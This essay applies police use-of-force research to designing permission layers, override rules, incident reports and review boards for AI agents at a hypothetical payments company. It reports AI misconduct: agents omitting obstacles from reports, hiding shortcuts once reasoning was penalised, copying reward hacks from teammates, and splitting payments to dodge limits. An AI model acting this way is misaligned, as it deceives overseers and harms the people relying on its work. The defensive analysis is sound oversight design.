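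Limiting each permission to a single use matters because agents can act many times at once. In each of 100 trials, the researchers made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission, and exactly one succeeded. The researchers work for a security technology company, and they tested the design with a simulated transfer on a small reference program. The result shows that the design can work, but not that it would withstand an attacker on a live payment system.

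### Rules that no approver can waive

A few actions are too dangerous for any approver to allow under pressure. Wu and colleagues put the rules against them in a "root policy" that sits above the everyday rules. An action must satisfy both sets. A team can add conditions to the root policy, but can't remove or weaken any. The payments company's root policy might contain three rules:

- No agent may delete the only backup of customer data.
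- No agent may pay an account that has not passed the fraud check.
- No agent may change the permission layer, its rules or its log.

The last rule protects the other two. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode similarly block an agent from turning off logging or editing its own permissions. In the simplified code above, the fraud check is a root rule because the line that blocks a payment comes before the line on the manager's approval.

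People must still be able to correct a root policy that turns out to be wrong, as PERF did when it added an exception for truck attacks to its ban on shooting at vehicles. But they should do it through a slow, separate process, such as a written proposal signed by two senior people from different departments. A manager who wants a payment to go out that afternoon should not be able to change the rule that stops it. The list of root policies should also be short, because a bad rule on it can't be fixed quickly.

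### Emergency overrides

Everyday rules need a faster way to make exceptions. Suppose criminals have stolen staff passwords, and the payments company wants an agent to revoke access for 300 accounts immediately. The normal rule limits the agent to ten accounts an hour, because a mistake could lock out the whole staff. The security manager on call could open an override that only lets that agent revoke access faster, and the layer would end it automatically after an hour. The root policy would still apply.

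The agent can request an override but must not be able to open one, because exceptions were the most common way around a rule in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A person who opens an override should have to record the reason, and someone else should review it on the next working day, even if nothing went wrong. If the company reviewed only the overrides that ended badly, staff could use the rest to avoid ordinary approval. Several overrides of the same rule in a month would suggest the rule is too strict.

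The technical part is feasible. Wu and colleagues ran 100 tests in which one process withdrew a permission just as another tried to use it, and every test ended in a valid state. They did not study whether managers open overrides only in real emergencies, so a company would have to learn that from its own reviews.

### Words that software can't check

Software can compare an amount with a limit or a date with a deadline, but it can't decide in the same way whether a deletion is "necessary" or a price is "reasonable". Someone has to apply those standards to each case, as with New York's duty to try "every other reasonable means" before shooting.

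A company can often encode part of such a term and leave the rest to judgment:

| Term in the policy | What the layer can check | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| A "necessary" deletion | An engineer asked for it, and a separate backup works | Whether anyone still needs the data |
| A "reasonable" price | It is within 10% of the supplier's earlier invoices | Whether the work was worth it |
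| A "suspicious" request | The account is new, or the supplier's name has changed | Whether the supplier's explanation is believable |
| An "emergency" | The manager on call has opened an override | Whether waiting would really do harm |

The checks in the middle column can settle the clear cases, such as a deletion with no working backup, and the layer can hold the others for an approver to review. It should show the approver which conditions each held action met, so they can concentrate on the question in the last column.

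An AI model can make some of these judgments when there are too many for people to make. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a model to decide whether a user's request covers what the agent is about to do. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from this model's input so that the agent can't persuade it to approve the action. But the model still sometimes concludes that the user consented when they didn't, and Anthropic has not found a change to its instructions that fixes this without unacceptable drawbacks. So when a model has to interpret a word like "necessary" for a high-impact action, it makes sense to let it hold or block the action but leave final permission to a person.

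## What must be reported, and by whom

When a manager decides a deletion is necessary, nobody can judge that decision later unless someone recorded the reasons. A reporting requirement is a duty to record an action and the reasons for it, whether or not harm followed. Police departments have long required reports when an officer fires a gun. In a 2013 federal survey, 96.4% of US agencies required officers to document firearm use, according to *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force*. Far fewer required a report when an officer drew a gun and didn't fire. Researchers have used that difference to study whether requiring the extra report is associated with fewer deaths.

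### Reporting a gun that nobody fired

Jennings and Rubado compared more than 1,100 city and county police departments in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (2017). They calculated each department's rate of fatal shootings from 5,141 deaths between 2000 and 2015, then looked for policies and community characteristics that were associated with higher or lower rates. The average was just under two deaths per 100,000 residents over the period, but New York had 2.3, Los Angeles 5.8 and some cities more than 12.

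Of the policies Jennings and Rubado tested, only a requirement to file a report after pointing a gun at someone without firing was associated with significantly lower death rates. About 46% of agencies had this rule in 2013. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority, they estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had adopted it, or about one fewer death per department every four years. The estimate assumes that the rule itself lowers the death rate.

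Jennings and Rubado warn that their data can't establish this. Their interviews with police officials suggest that the agencies that choose the rule may be the ones most committed to good practice, and they may also train or supervise their officers better. Another weakness is that the survey recorded each agency's rules in 2013, while the deaths go back to 2000, so some agencies may have lacked the rule for much of the period. Norwich, Connecticut, for example, added its rule only around 2009.

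Researchers have proposed two ways that requiring officers to report pointing a gun at someone could reduce deaths. Officers may take the rule as a sign that their department is serious about avoiding unnecessary force, or they may hesitate before pointing a gun because they would have to file a report. Hesitation could put officers in danger, but a separate analysis found no relationship between the rule and the rate at which officers were killed.

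The same kind of rule took effect in Dallas on January 1, 2013, requiring police to report each time they pointed a gun at a person. Shjarback, White and Bishopp (2021), in the journal *Injury Prevention*, compared the ten years before the rule with the six years after it. According to their newspaper article about the results, excerpted by the Texas blog Grits for Breakfast (2021), police shootings fell by 15%, from an average of 15.3 a year to 13.0, and the proportion in which an officer was injured did not rise.

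The largest change was in shootings where an officer mistook something harmless, such as a phone, for a gun. These fell from 18% to 4% of the shootings that involved a real or imagined gun. The rule might be expected to prevent these shootings, because an officer who waits before drawing has more time to see what a person is holding. But the numbers are small. Dallas had about 153 shootings in the earlier period and 78 in the later one, so the percentages represent at most about 28 mistaken shootings in ten years and 3 in six years.

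The timing also weakens the case that the rule caused the drop. The statistical analysis found a gradual decline that began only in late 2015, almost three years after officers had to start reporting. A delay that long leaves room for other causes, although a new habit may take time to spread through a department. The averages also come from one city with no comparison group. Shjarback and colleagues say they can only speculate about how the rule worked. The Dallas result makes the association across agencies somewhat more believable, but neither study shows that requiring reports caused the drop.

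A company that borrows this idea has to define exactly what triggers a report. A rule that covers only pointing a gun would miss an officer who draws one without pointing it at anyone. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's model policy covers drawing too, by treating unholstering, pointing and firing a gun all as deadly force. Similarly, a company could require reports only of deletions an AI agent carries out, or of all the deletions it attempts, including those the permission layer blocks.

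### Explaining a stop to a supervisor

Stronger causal evidence comes from New York, where the police changed the reporting rule for street stops overnight. Officers could stop, question and sometimes search people they suspected of a crime. They made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011, and from 2008 to 2012 almost 90% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers recorded each stop on a form that was mostly check boxes.

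On March 5, 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to give their supervisors a written account of why they had made each stop. Officers were already supposed to write such details in their notebooks, but now they also had to photocopy the entry and hand it in after every shift. The order came one day after lawyers suing the city had asked for written justifications, which they had been requesting without success for ten years, so officers had little chance to change their behavior in advance.

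Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, measured how often officers found a weapon in about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which they suspected someone of carrying one illegally. He looked for a sudden change on the day of the 2013 order, because crime and staffing are unlikely to have changed suddenly that day. A comparison of yearly averages would have mixed the order's effect with those of everything else that happened that year.

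Before the order, about 3.5% of these stops produced a weapon. The rate then rose immediately by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The 5-point estimate simply compares the averages before and after the order, so later events could have affected it. When Mummolo used all the stops and allowed for trends over time, the estimates were 1 to 3 points. Even a 1-point increase is large relative to the starting rate.

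The rate improved because officers made fewer fruitless stops. By the highest estimate, weapon stops fell by about 120 a day, while the number that produced a weapon didn't change at first. Stops had also fallen sharply in 2012, before the order, but the rate didn't improve then. So officers seem to have become more selective because of the order, not simply because they were making fewer stops.

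Mummolo also interviewed six officers, several of whom described a new fear of scrutiny. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. Six people can't represent a force of more than 30,000, but their account fits the design of the order. Officers had long had to write down their reasons, but supervisors had rarely looked at them unless someone complained. Under the order, a supervisor would now receive those reasons every day.

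Officers could have produced the same numbers by hiding unsuccessful weapon stops. If they had recorded those stops under other suspected crimes, stops in the other categories should have risen, but they fell too. Officers could also have left the stops unrecorded. This is riskier for officers in uniform, because people can identify them in a complaint, yet the improvement among uniformed officers was nearly the same as in the full data. These checks make false reporting an unlikely explanation for the sudden change, although they can't rule it out.

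The longer-term effects are less clear. Officers found far fewer weapons in the following months and years, and Mummolo can't tell whether the order contributed to that. Homicides did not jump after the order, and he found no evidence that it closed the racial gap in how often stops produced a weapon. *Simulating Reform* (2026) reports that recorded stops fell below 10,000 a year by 2020, after a federal court ruled against the program, but that count excludes any stops officers didn't record.

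### When a report leads to punishment

New York's 1972 ban on warning shots gave officers a reason to report them as accidents, and many more officers then said they had "tripped on curbs". According to Fyfe, the department's review board generally recommended discipline for a warning shot but usually sent officers who had fired by accident to a retraining class without punishment.

Fyfe's counts allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered:

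| Officers per week who reported | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Firing only warning shots | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Firing by accident | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Reports of accidents rose by about 0.5 a week, while reports of warning shots fell by about 2.9. Even if all the additional accidents were really warning shots, relabeling would explain only about a sixth of the fall. The rest must be a mixture of warning shots that officers stopped firing and shots they didn't report at all.

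Fyfe thought few shots went unreported. An officer who had fired justifiably faced no discipline for the shot but would face a charge for failing to report it, so most unreported shots would be questionable ones. Even then, an officer would be unlikely to stay silent after hitting someone, or when a colleague might report the shot, and New York's police rarely worked alone. A shot fired into the air with no witness was the easiest to leave unreported.

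A company can create the same incentive. Suppose the payments company disciplines employees whose agents delete data without authorization, but treats software errors as a technical matter. Its staff will soon start reporting unauthorized deletions as software errors. The company can reduce this problem by asking for facts that are hard to relabel, such as the command, the instructions the agent had received and the number of records it erased. Someone with nothing to gain from the answer should then decide whether the event was an error or a breach.

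### System logs and an agent's own account

For AI agents, most of those facts can come from a system log, which the permission layer or other software writes automatically and which includes the time, the command, the result and any error message. An agent's own account is text that the model writes about what it did and why. Both may appear in the same file, but a log the agent can't edit deserves more trust, because the agent can leave anything out of its own account.

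A log records only actions that pass through the logging software, and 50,000 entries a week are too many for anyone to read. The log also shows that an agent deleted a file, but not why. The agent's own account can explain the purpose and direct a reader to the entries that matter, as long as the reader treats the account as a claim to check.

Newer models don't necessarily write more complete accounts. In simulated workplace tasks, two models that OpenAI released in November 2026 took fewer improper actions than their predecessor. But in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A company that looked only at the agents' actions would have missed the decline in reporting.

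An omission like this can do harm even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose the payments company asks an agent to check 200 invoices against a list of approved suppliers. The list is missing, so the agent uses last month's copy and reports that all 200 invoices match. The finance manager has no reason to doubt the result, and the company pays a supplier it dropped two weeks ago.

OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. That is a good reason to ask the agent, in every report, what it could not find, open or finish. A company can also have software compare the answer with the log. If the log contains a "file not found" error and the agent reports no obstacles, the software can send the report to a person. This check doesn't need the agent's cooperation, because the log contains the failed attempt whether or not the agent reports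 it.

Penalties can make an agent's account of its actions worse, much as they did with New York's warning shots. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works out what to do. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this does not show that it took fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

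The comparison with police has limits. Officers who blamed a curb presumably did so knowingly, while training can change what a model writes without any intention to deceive. The Google result also comes from one accidental run, and most companies that use agents don't train them. But they do choose between models and rewrite instructions. A team that replaces an agent whenever its reports mention a problem, and keeps one whose reports mention none, may end up favoring agents that leave problems out. It would be fairer to compare agents by the share of problems in their logs that they disclosed.

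### Whether writing reasons can restrain an agent

The police studies suggest that a duty to report can change what people do as well as what others know about it. The same duty probably wouldn't restrain an AI agent directly. Paperwork may make an officer hesitate because it takes time at the end of a shift, but an agent can write a page of justification in seconds. New York's officers also worried that supervisors would punish them for bad stops, while an agent has no pay or promotion to lose.

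Writing might still help if it made an agent notice that it had no good reason to act, but the evidence is discouraging. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, agents that broke a rule had usually written the rule out first, and they had a justification ready. An agent that must give a reason will probably find one. A small benefit remains possible, because the agents in those experiments were under pressure to finish an impossible task and none had to fill in a report for a skeptical reader.

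A report can restrain an agent more reliably if the permission layer requires part of it before the action runs. For example, before deleting production data, the agent might have to name a backup, which the layer then tests. If there is no working backup, the layer blocks the deletion regardless of the agent's written reasons, which are useful mainly to people who review the case later.

The effect Mummolo found would have to come through the people responsible for the agents. The company can name an owner for each agent, an employee who answers for what it does, and require that person to explain its high-impact actions to a manager. Reporting can take up the owner's time and hurt their reputation, though it doesn't burden the agent. An owner who has to explain the same unnecessary deletion every week can remove the agent's ability to make it, which would be the counterpart of an officer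 passing up a weak stop.

The owner's duty to explain actions has to be small enough to take seriously. If the owners at the payments company spent five minutes explaining each of its 100 weekly high-impact actions, they would need more than eight hours a week in total. Explaining only the 24 requests that reach a manager each week would take two hours. The log and the agent's account would be enough for the rest, unless something went wrong.

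Owners will be tempted to let the agent write their explanations too, which would remove most of the effort and much of the thought. A ban on drafting with AI would be hard to enforce, so it would be simpler for the manager to pick a few reports each week and ask their owners about them in person. An owner who has not read the report will find that uncomfortable, and New York's experience suggests that expecting a report to be read matters more than being required to write it.

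All of this applies findings about police officers to software teams, where they may not hold. Owners may have less control over an agent than officers have over their own decisions, or they may treat the reports as a formality. The company could test this by first requiring explanations from owners in only half of its teams, then comparing the number of unnecessary high-impact actions in each half.

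### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Police departments that record only shootings can't learn from encounters that ended well, but those that require reports on pointed guns routinely collect some of these near misses. Phoenix began requiring such reports in 2019, the year after its officers were involved in 44 shootings, the most of any US city. Its chief said the log would give the department an idea of how often officers calmed a situation that could have turned deadly, according to Fronteras Desk's *Phoenix Starts Tracking When Police Officers Point Guns At People* (2019).

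An agent's near misses are easier to collect, because a permission layer records blocked actions automatically, so nobody has to admit to them. But the company shouldn't ask for a full report on every block. An automated check on every action would produce about 200 false alarms a week, and staff who had to write up each one would soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

Requiring full reports only for blocked high-impact actions keeps the number of reports manageable. At the error rates from Anthropic's tests, the check would stop an average of about 1.8 of the 2 bad actions each week and wrongly block about 0.4 of the 98 good ones. That is roughly two reports a week, most of them about real dangers. The software can just count the other blocks, so that someone notices if one agent suddenly accounts for many of them.

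The layer will still miss some events, and people have to report those. The payments company could require a report whenever:

- an approver refuses an action because it would have done serious harm;
- someone reverses a harmful action before a customer suffers from it, for example by restoring deleted data or recalling a payment;
- someone discovers that an agent had a credential or tool it should not have had, even if it never used it;
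- an agent reaches a system by a route that the permission layer does not cover.

Whoever notices the event should have to report it, whether or not they own the agent. An engineer who finds a stray credential may be the only one who knows about it. If reporting it gets the engineer or the agent's owner into trouble, the next one may go unreported. So the company should promise not to punish people for honest mistakes they report promptly, and penalize only reckless conduct and hiding an event. The log makes that promise easier to keep because the company can check a report against a record that the person reporting did not write. Near misses are also useful statistically because they are more common than disasters.

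### A sample report

The permission layer held the $8,400 payment because the supplier's bank account was only 12 days old. Suppose the finance manager then phones the supplier and learns that the new account belongs to a criminal. No money has moved, but the event is a near miss and needs a full report.

The last column of the completed form below gives the source of each entry. The agent supplied only two entries, and software found that one of them conflicts with the log.

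| Question | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent try to do, and when? | Pay $8,400 on invoice 2071, Tuesday, 9:42 a.m. | Permission layer's log |
| What had someone asked it to do? | "Pay all approved invoices due this week" | Original instruction, copied in full |
| What facts did the rule use? | The invoice matched a purchase order. The account had passed the fraud check and been on file for 12 days. | Supplier and invoice databases |
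| What happened to the action? | Held, because the account was less than 30 days old | Permission layer's log |
| Did any earlier step fail? | Yes. At 9:41 a.m. the agent could not open the supplier's payment history. | Permission layer's log |
| Why did the agent want to take this action? | "The invoice matches the purchase order and is due on Friday." | Agent |
| What could the agent not find, open or finish? | "Nothing" | Agent |
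| Does the agent's account match the log? | No. It left out the payment history it could not open. | Automatic comparison |
| Who decided, and why? | The finance manager refused. The supplier, phoned on its old number, had not changed banks. | Finance manager |
| How did this come about? | A second agent had copied the new bank details from an email. It can no longer edit bank details. | Owner of the second agent |
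| Was there harm, a near miss or neither? | Near miss | Reviewer from another team |
| Who has read this report? | The head of payments, Wednesday, 11:15 a.m. | Head of payments |

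## Reviewing each case and acting on it

The head of payments has read the report on the $8,400 payment, but someone still has to decide whether an agent or a person broke a rule and what the company should change. New York's police department created a board to make such decisions in 1972, when it adopted its stricter shooting rule.

### New York's review board

The Chief of Operations, the department's highest-ranking officer, chaired the Firearms Discharge Review Board. The other members were two deputy police commissioners and the supervisor of the police academy's firearms unit. The board could hold hearings and question the officer who had fired, that officer's commander, any other officer, and civilian witnesses.

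The board had six possible findings and could combine them. By August 1976 it had decided 2,155 cases, which Fyfe sorted by the most serious finding in each:

| Finding | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the law and department policy | 1,525 | 70.8% |
| Justified, but the officer needs more training | 395 | 18.3% |
| Legal, but against policy and deserving discipline | 167 | 7.7% |
| Apparently illegal, and a matter for a prosecutor | 26 | 1.2% |
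| The officer should move to a less sensitive job | 13 | 0.6% |
| The officer needs psychological testing or alcohol counseling | 29 | 1.3% |

Because Fyfe counted each case only once, transfers were more common than the table shows. When a narcotics officer broke the rule, for example, the board often recommended both discipline and a move to office work or a quieter district.

The board recommended training more than twice as often as discipline. A criminal court can only convict or acquit, but the board could also correct an officer who had broken no rule and still handled a situation badly. During the years Fyfe studied, every officer acquitted in court over a shooting then faced a departmental trial.

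The board's findings were only recommendations to the officer's commander, so their effect depended on what the commander did with them. The approval rate of 70.8% doesn't show whether the board judged well, because either a lenient board or a careful police force could produce it.

Police gunfire in New York kept falling while the board was at work. *The Administrative Control of Deadly Force*, a study of how police chiefs try to limit shootings, reports that shots fired fell from 556 in 1973 to 364 in 1979, and deaths from 54 to 30. But the board and the stricter rule began together, so their effects are hard to separate. Philadelphia is a better test of enforcement because, for several years, its leaders did not enforce a law against many police shootings.

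### Philadelphia with and without enforcement

Three changes in Philadelphia followed one another within seven years:

| Date | What changed | Police shootings afterward |
|---|---|---|
| June 1973 | Pennsylvania's legislature limited deadly force mostly to protecting life | No significant change |
| December 1974 | The department abolished its own restrictive rule | Rose by an average of 20% a year until 1980 |
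| 1980 | A new commissioner restored essentially the same rule | Fatal shootings fell by 67% in one year |

Shelfer (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics*, describes the first change as a new department rule. But according to White's more detailed history, it was a state law, and the department already had a restrictive rule, though White doubts how far officers followed it. The mayor, Frank Rizzo, had said when he was police commissioner that the way to treat criminals was "spacco il capo", Italian for "break their heads", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Frank Rizzo leaves a legacy of unchecked police brutality and division* (2020).

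Rizzo and his police commissioner, Joseph O'Neill, argued that the new state law was invalid until the legislature defined which felonies it covered. They then abolished the department's own rule. O'Neill also assigned police shootings to homicide detectives instead of internal affairs, the unit that investigates officers. A 1979 Justice Department memo called the investigations inadequate and said the chief of detectives refused to discipline or even admonish officers for bad shootings.

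Philadelphia's officers became far more likely than New York's to shoot unarmed people who posed little threat. White cites a study by Fyfe that found a ratio of 37 to 1 for unarmed people who had not attacked anyone. Most of those shootings broke state law, yet prosecutors charged none of the officers. The law stayed in force throughout, but it did little to restrain officers whose leaders rejected it.

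Voters elected a reform mayor, Bill Green, in 1979, and his commissioner, Morton Solomon, restored the old rule. Cory (1981) reports in *Philadelphia* that Solomon also returned shooting investigations to internal affairs and set up a firearms review board to recommend discipline. The written rule still let officers fire at some fleeing burglars, but Solomon told them not to shoot when in doubt. In the first five months, police killed 6 people and wounded 12, compared with 8 and 24 in the same months a year earlier.

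### What the Philadelphia figures can support

The number of people shot in those five months fell by 44%, but deaths fell by only two. White reports that deaths fell by 67% over a full year but doesn't show the yearly counts, and his records have a gap from 1979 to 1986. In a later study he took some monthly totals from newspaper archives. If he used them to fill that gap, the source of the data changed just before the policy did, and newspapers may not report shootings that only wound someone. Even the better-documented years are uncertain, because Waegel's *Use of Lethal Force by Police* (1984) counted 459 police shootings from 1970 to 1978, while White counted 643.

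A drop in crime probably doesn't explain the change in 1980. White (2003), in *Examining the Impact of External Influences on Police Use of Deadly Force*, studied 982 shootings over 23 years and found no apparent link between their yearly rate and homicides, arrests for violence or the city's population. The exception was the late 1980s, when violence and police shootings rose together. The use of 1979 as the comparison year is a bigger problem. It came after five years of growth and was probably a very bad year, so some improvement might have come anyway.

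The written rule, the investigators, the review board and the commissioner also changed at about the same time. *Controlling police decisions to use deadly force* (White, 2001) concludes that a formal policy can reduce shootings but that a chief's personal philosophy can outweigh it. The evidence for the second claim is better, because shootings didn't fall after the 1973 law and then rose for years while it remained in force. It is harder to tell from one city how much enforcement adds to a good rule.

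Shelfer's own research gives another reason not to rely on a written rule. Among 114 large city police departments, those with more restrictive policies did not use force less often. But the sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and Shelfer compared what the policies required, not how strictly chiefs enforced them. One chief quoted in *The Administrative Control of Deadly Force* thought enforcement was the main difference between departments with similar rules: "It's the whole approach the top guy takes to the problem."

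The payments company could repeat Philadelphia's mistake without abolishing any rules. Suppose its chief executive praises a team for paying every supplier before the end of the quarter, knowing that the team opened emergency overrides to do it. Other teams will learn that the rule on overrides doesn't matter much.

### Breaches that other agents copy

AI agents can also learn from what others get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how software grades the work. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code contained a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could follow them by submitting correct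 code that failed, or by stopping and reporting the problem.

Some agents worked alone. Others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which gave these results:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
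| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a notice that an audit had reversed this and penalized the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so only the large differences matter. Rejection reduced cheating, but a third of the agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always caught. That is about five times the rate among agents working alone. In Vaid's other tests, most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

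Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label, they copied it far more often if the label was "accepted". Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one added sentence, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

Agents copied even rejected cheats, which permission can't explain. Vaid's other explanation is that the record shows agents how to cheat, since it includes a teammate's working code for passing an otherwise impossible test. In most of the experiments, agents also couldn't tell from the label "rejected" that code had broken a rule, because software rejected any code that failed the visible tests, including honest solutions.

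Explicit warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that wasn't labeled as one. That fell to 12 of 80 when an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Warnings also made almost no difference when an honest agent put them in the shared record instead of the team chat.

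Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings. An agent was more likely to cheat if at least one neighbor had cheated (44%) than if none had (2%).

Cheating can carry over to later tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with a baseline of 32% among agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline.

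These were all programming tasks with a test that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. An agent that pays invoices can usually finish its task honestly. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company therefore has to test the model it uses, and test it alongside other agents, since gpt-5.6-luna looked fairly safe by itself.

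Earlier research cited by Vaid also found that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have. Something similar may have happened in Philadelphia, where officers could see that colleagues who shot illegally faced no charges. But citywide totals can't show whether one officer's conduct influenced another's.

For the payments company, the danger is a breach that looks like a success. Suppose that, before the company limited its monthly payments to each supplier, an agent split a $30,000 invoice into four to avoid the $10,000 limit, and all four payments went through. Other agents that read the task history would find a method that worked and a system that accepted it. After discovering the breach, the company should:

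- mark the payments as a breach and state which rule they broke;
- remove the method from any history or notes that agents read, and keep a copy for the reviewers;
- warn the other agents directly, in their instructions;
- restart any agent that has already seen the method.

Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading, but an agent can't copy one it never sees. Closing the loophole is still the most reliable remedy.

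### What can replace discipline for an agent

*The Administrative Control of Deadly Force* describes four ways in which police chiefs tried to control shootings. Some punished mistakes severely, and one summed up his policy as "Any guy who makes a mistake gets his ass." Others investigated every shooting but seldom acted on the result. A third group relied on retraining, and a fourth tried to avoid dangerous situations, for example by breaking off risky chases and moving officers with repeated problems to desk jobs. The study does not compare the results of the four approaches. Severe punishment is of little use to a company because an AI agent has no career to lose, but retraining and avoiding dangerous situations both have close equivalents for agents.

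**Narrowing an agent's permissions** is like moving a police officer to desk duty. It should usually come first because it works whatever caused the breach. If an agent has deleted the wrong data, the company can remove its credential for production systems while it investigates. The drawback is that the agent can no longer do legitimate work that requires those permissions.

**Changed instructions** are suitable if the agent missed or misread a rule. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents broke rules far less often when the user stated them directly than when they appeared in a document. A new instruction can fail or make things worse, so the company should recreate the case in a test system and run it many times. Even after 60 runs without a breach, the true rate could still be 5%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for deletions. That rate is too high to rely on the instruction alone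 for a high-impact action.

**Retraining** changes the model itself. Most companies can't do this, but they can send the case to the model's developer. Anthropic's training worked much better when its examples included the reasoning behind the right answer, so a developer can't expect to fix the problem by showing the model the answer alone.

**Withdrawal** means taking the agent out of service or replacing its model. It makes sense if breaches continue after other changes, or if nobody can explain them. Suspending a police officer takes one person off duty, but a company may run 50 copies of the same agent with the same instructions. If one copy has a fault, the others probably have it too, so the company has to withdraw or restrict them all.

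A company can also act much faster than a police department. In one of White's cases, an off-duty Philadelphia officer fought outside a bar with a man who shot him in the foot and fled. The officer fired 14 rounds and killed the man, hitting him several times in the back as he lay face down. In March 1991 the same officer killed someone else in an argument at a wedding. A court acquitted him of the first shooting, and the department fired him, but he won his job back at arbitration. The payments company can suspend an agent's access within seconds of a suspected breach, before anyone has reached a finding, and no arbitrator can order it restored.

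### Consequences for the owner

None of these measures gives anyone a reason to set up the next agent more carefully. That reason has to come from consequences for the agent's named owner. The consequences should depend on what the owner knew and could control, not on how much damage the agent did. Otherwise, two owners who made the same mistake would be treated differently because one was lucky.

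If the owner followed the policy and the agent did something nobody could reasonably expect, the owner should help fix the problem and face no penalty. An owner who gave the agent a credential it didn't need, or ignored an earlier near miss, could be required to get a second person's agreement before widening any agent's permissions. An owner who hides a breach or opens an override without an emergency should face ordinary discipline. Punishing whoever has the most breaches would be a mistake, because owners could lower their counts by reporting fewer.

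The owner may also be the wrong person to blame. New York's board could question an officer's commander, and a company's reviewers should be able to question the owner's manager. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents broke more rules when they were under pressure to finish. If a manager set a deadline that the team could meet only by skipping approvals, the manager should answer for it.

### A review procedure for the payments company

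The company can't review all 50,000 actions its agents take each week, or even examine all 100 high-impact ones closely. It could start with four kinds of case:

| Case | Expected number | Who reviews it | Time limit for a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad high-impact action that went ahead | About 11 a year | A panel of three | Five working days |
| A blocked high-impact action or other near miss | About 3 a week | One reviewer from another team | Three working days |
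| An emergency override | A few a month | One reviewer from another team | The next working day |
| A high-impact action that nobody questioned | A sample of 10 a week | One reviewer from another team | The end of the following week |

If a near miss takes 45 minutes to review, a sampled action takes ten minutes, and each panel member spends three hours on a case, the work in the first, second and fourth rows would take about six hours of staff time a week. The time limits apply to findings, but software should suspend the relevant credential as soon as someone reports a serious breach.

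The random sample will miss most bad actions. If 11 go ahead each year among 5,200 high-impact actions, a one-in-ten sample will include about one of them. The sample is mainly meant to show whether the rules and the approvers are working as intended. To find more breaches, the company could take half the sample from riskier groups, such as payments just below the limit. Police records show why this can help. White cites a study in which New York's department disapproved 40% of off-duty shootings, far above the share of all cases in which its board recommended discipline or charges.

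The panel needs both authority and technical knowledge. New York's board combined them by including the head of the firearms unit. The company could appoint a senior manager from outside payments, an engineer who understands the permission layer and someone responsible for customers' data. Nobody should review an agent they own or an action they approved. In a few of the cities covered by *The Administrative Control of Deadly Force*, the head of the shooting review board also led the SWAT team, whose officers handle some of the most dangerous calls.

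The panel's decisions should also be more than recommendations. They could take effect after two days unless an executive overrules them in writing and gives a reason. Executives could still correct a bad decision, but they couldn't block one by ignoring it.

New York's six findings can be adapted for agents, with the addition of a finding that the rule itself was wrong. The original six concerned only the officer or the shot.

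| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| Within policy | No action |
| Within policy, but poorly handled | Change the agent's instructions and test them |
| Against policy | Narrow the agent's permissions, and decide whether the owner or a manager was at fault |
| Possibly illegal | Preserve the records and send the case to the company's lawyers |
| Wrong agent for the job | Move the work to a more limited agent or to a person |
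| Cause unknown | Keep the agent out of service while engineers try to reproduce the problem |
| The rule was at fault | Send a proposed change to whoever maintains the policy |

The reviewer would make two findings about the agent that tried to pay the $8,400 invoice. The agent stayed within policy, because it sent the payment through the permission layer, which held it. But it handled the task poorly, because it failed to open the supplier's payment history and then reported that nothing was missing. Its owner would change its instructions and test whether it now reports a missing file.

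The second agent had copied the criminal's bank details from an email. If its permissions allowed this and no rule forbade it, the rules were at fault. The company has already stopped that agent from editing bank details, but another agent could make the same mistake. A new rule should therefore require a person to confirm any change by phoning the supplier's old number. The owner would face no penalty unless there had been an earlier warning about the same behavior.

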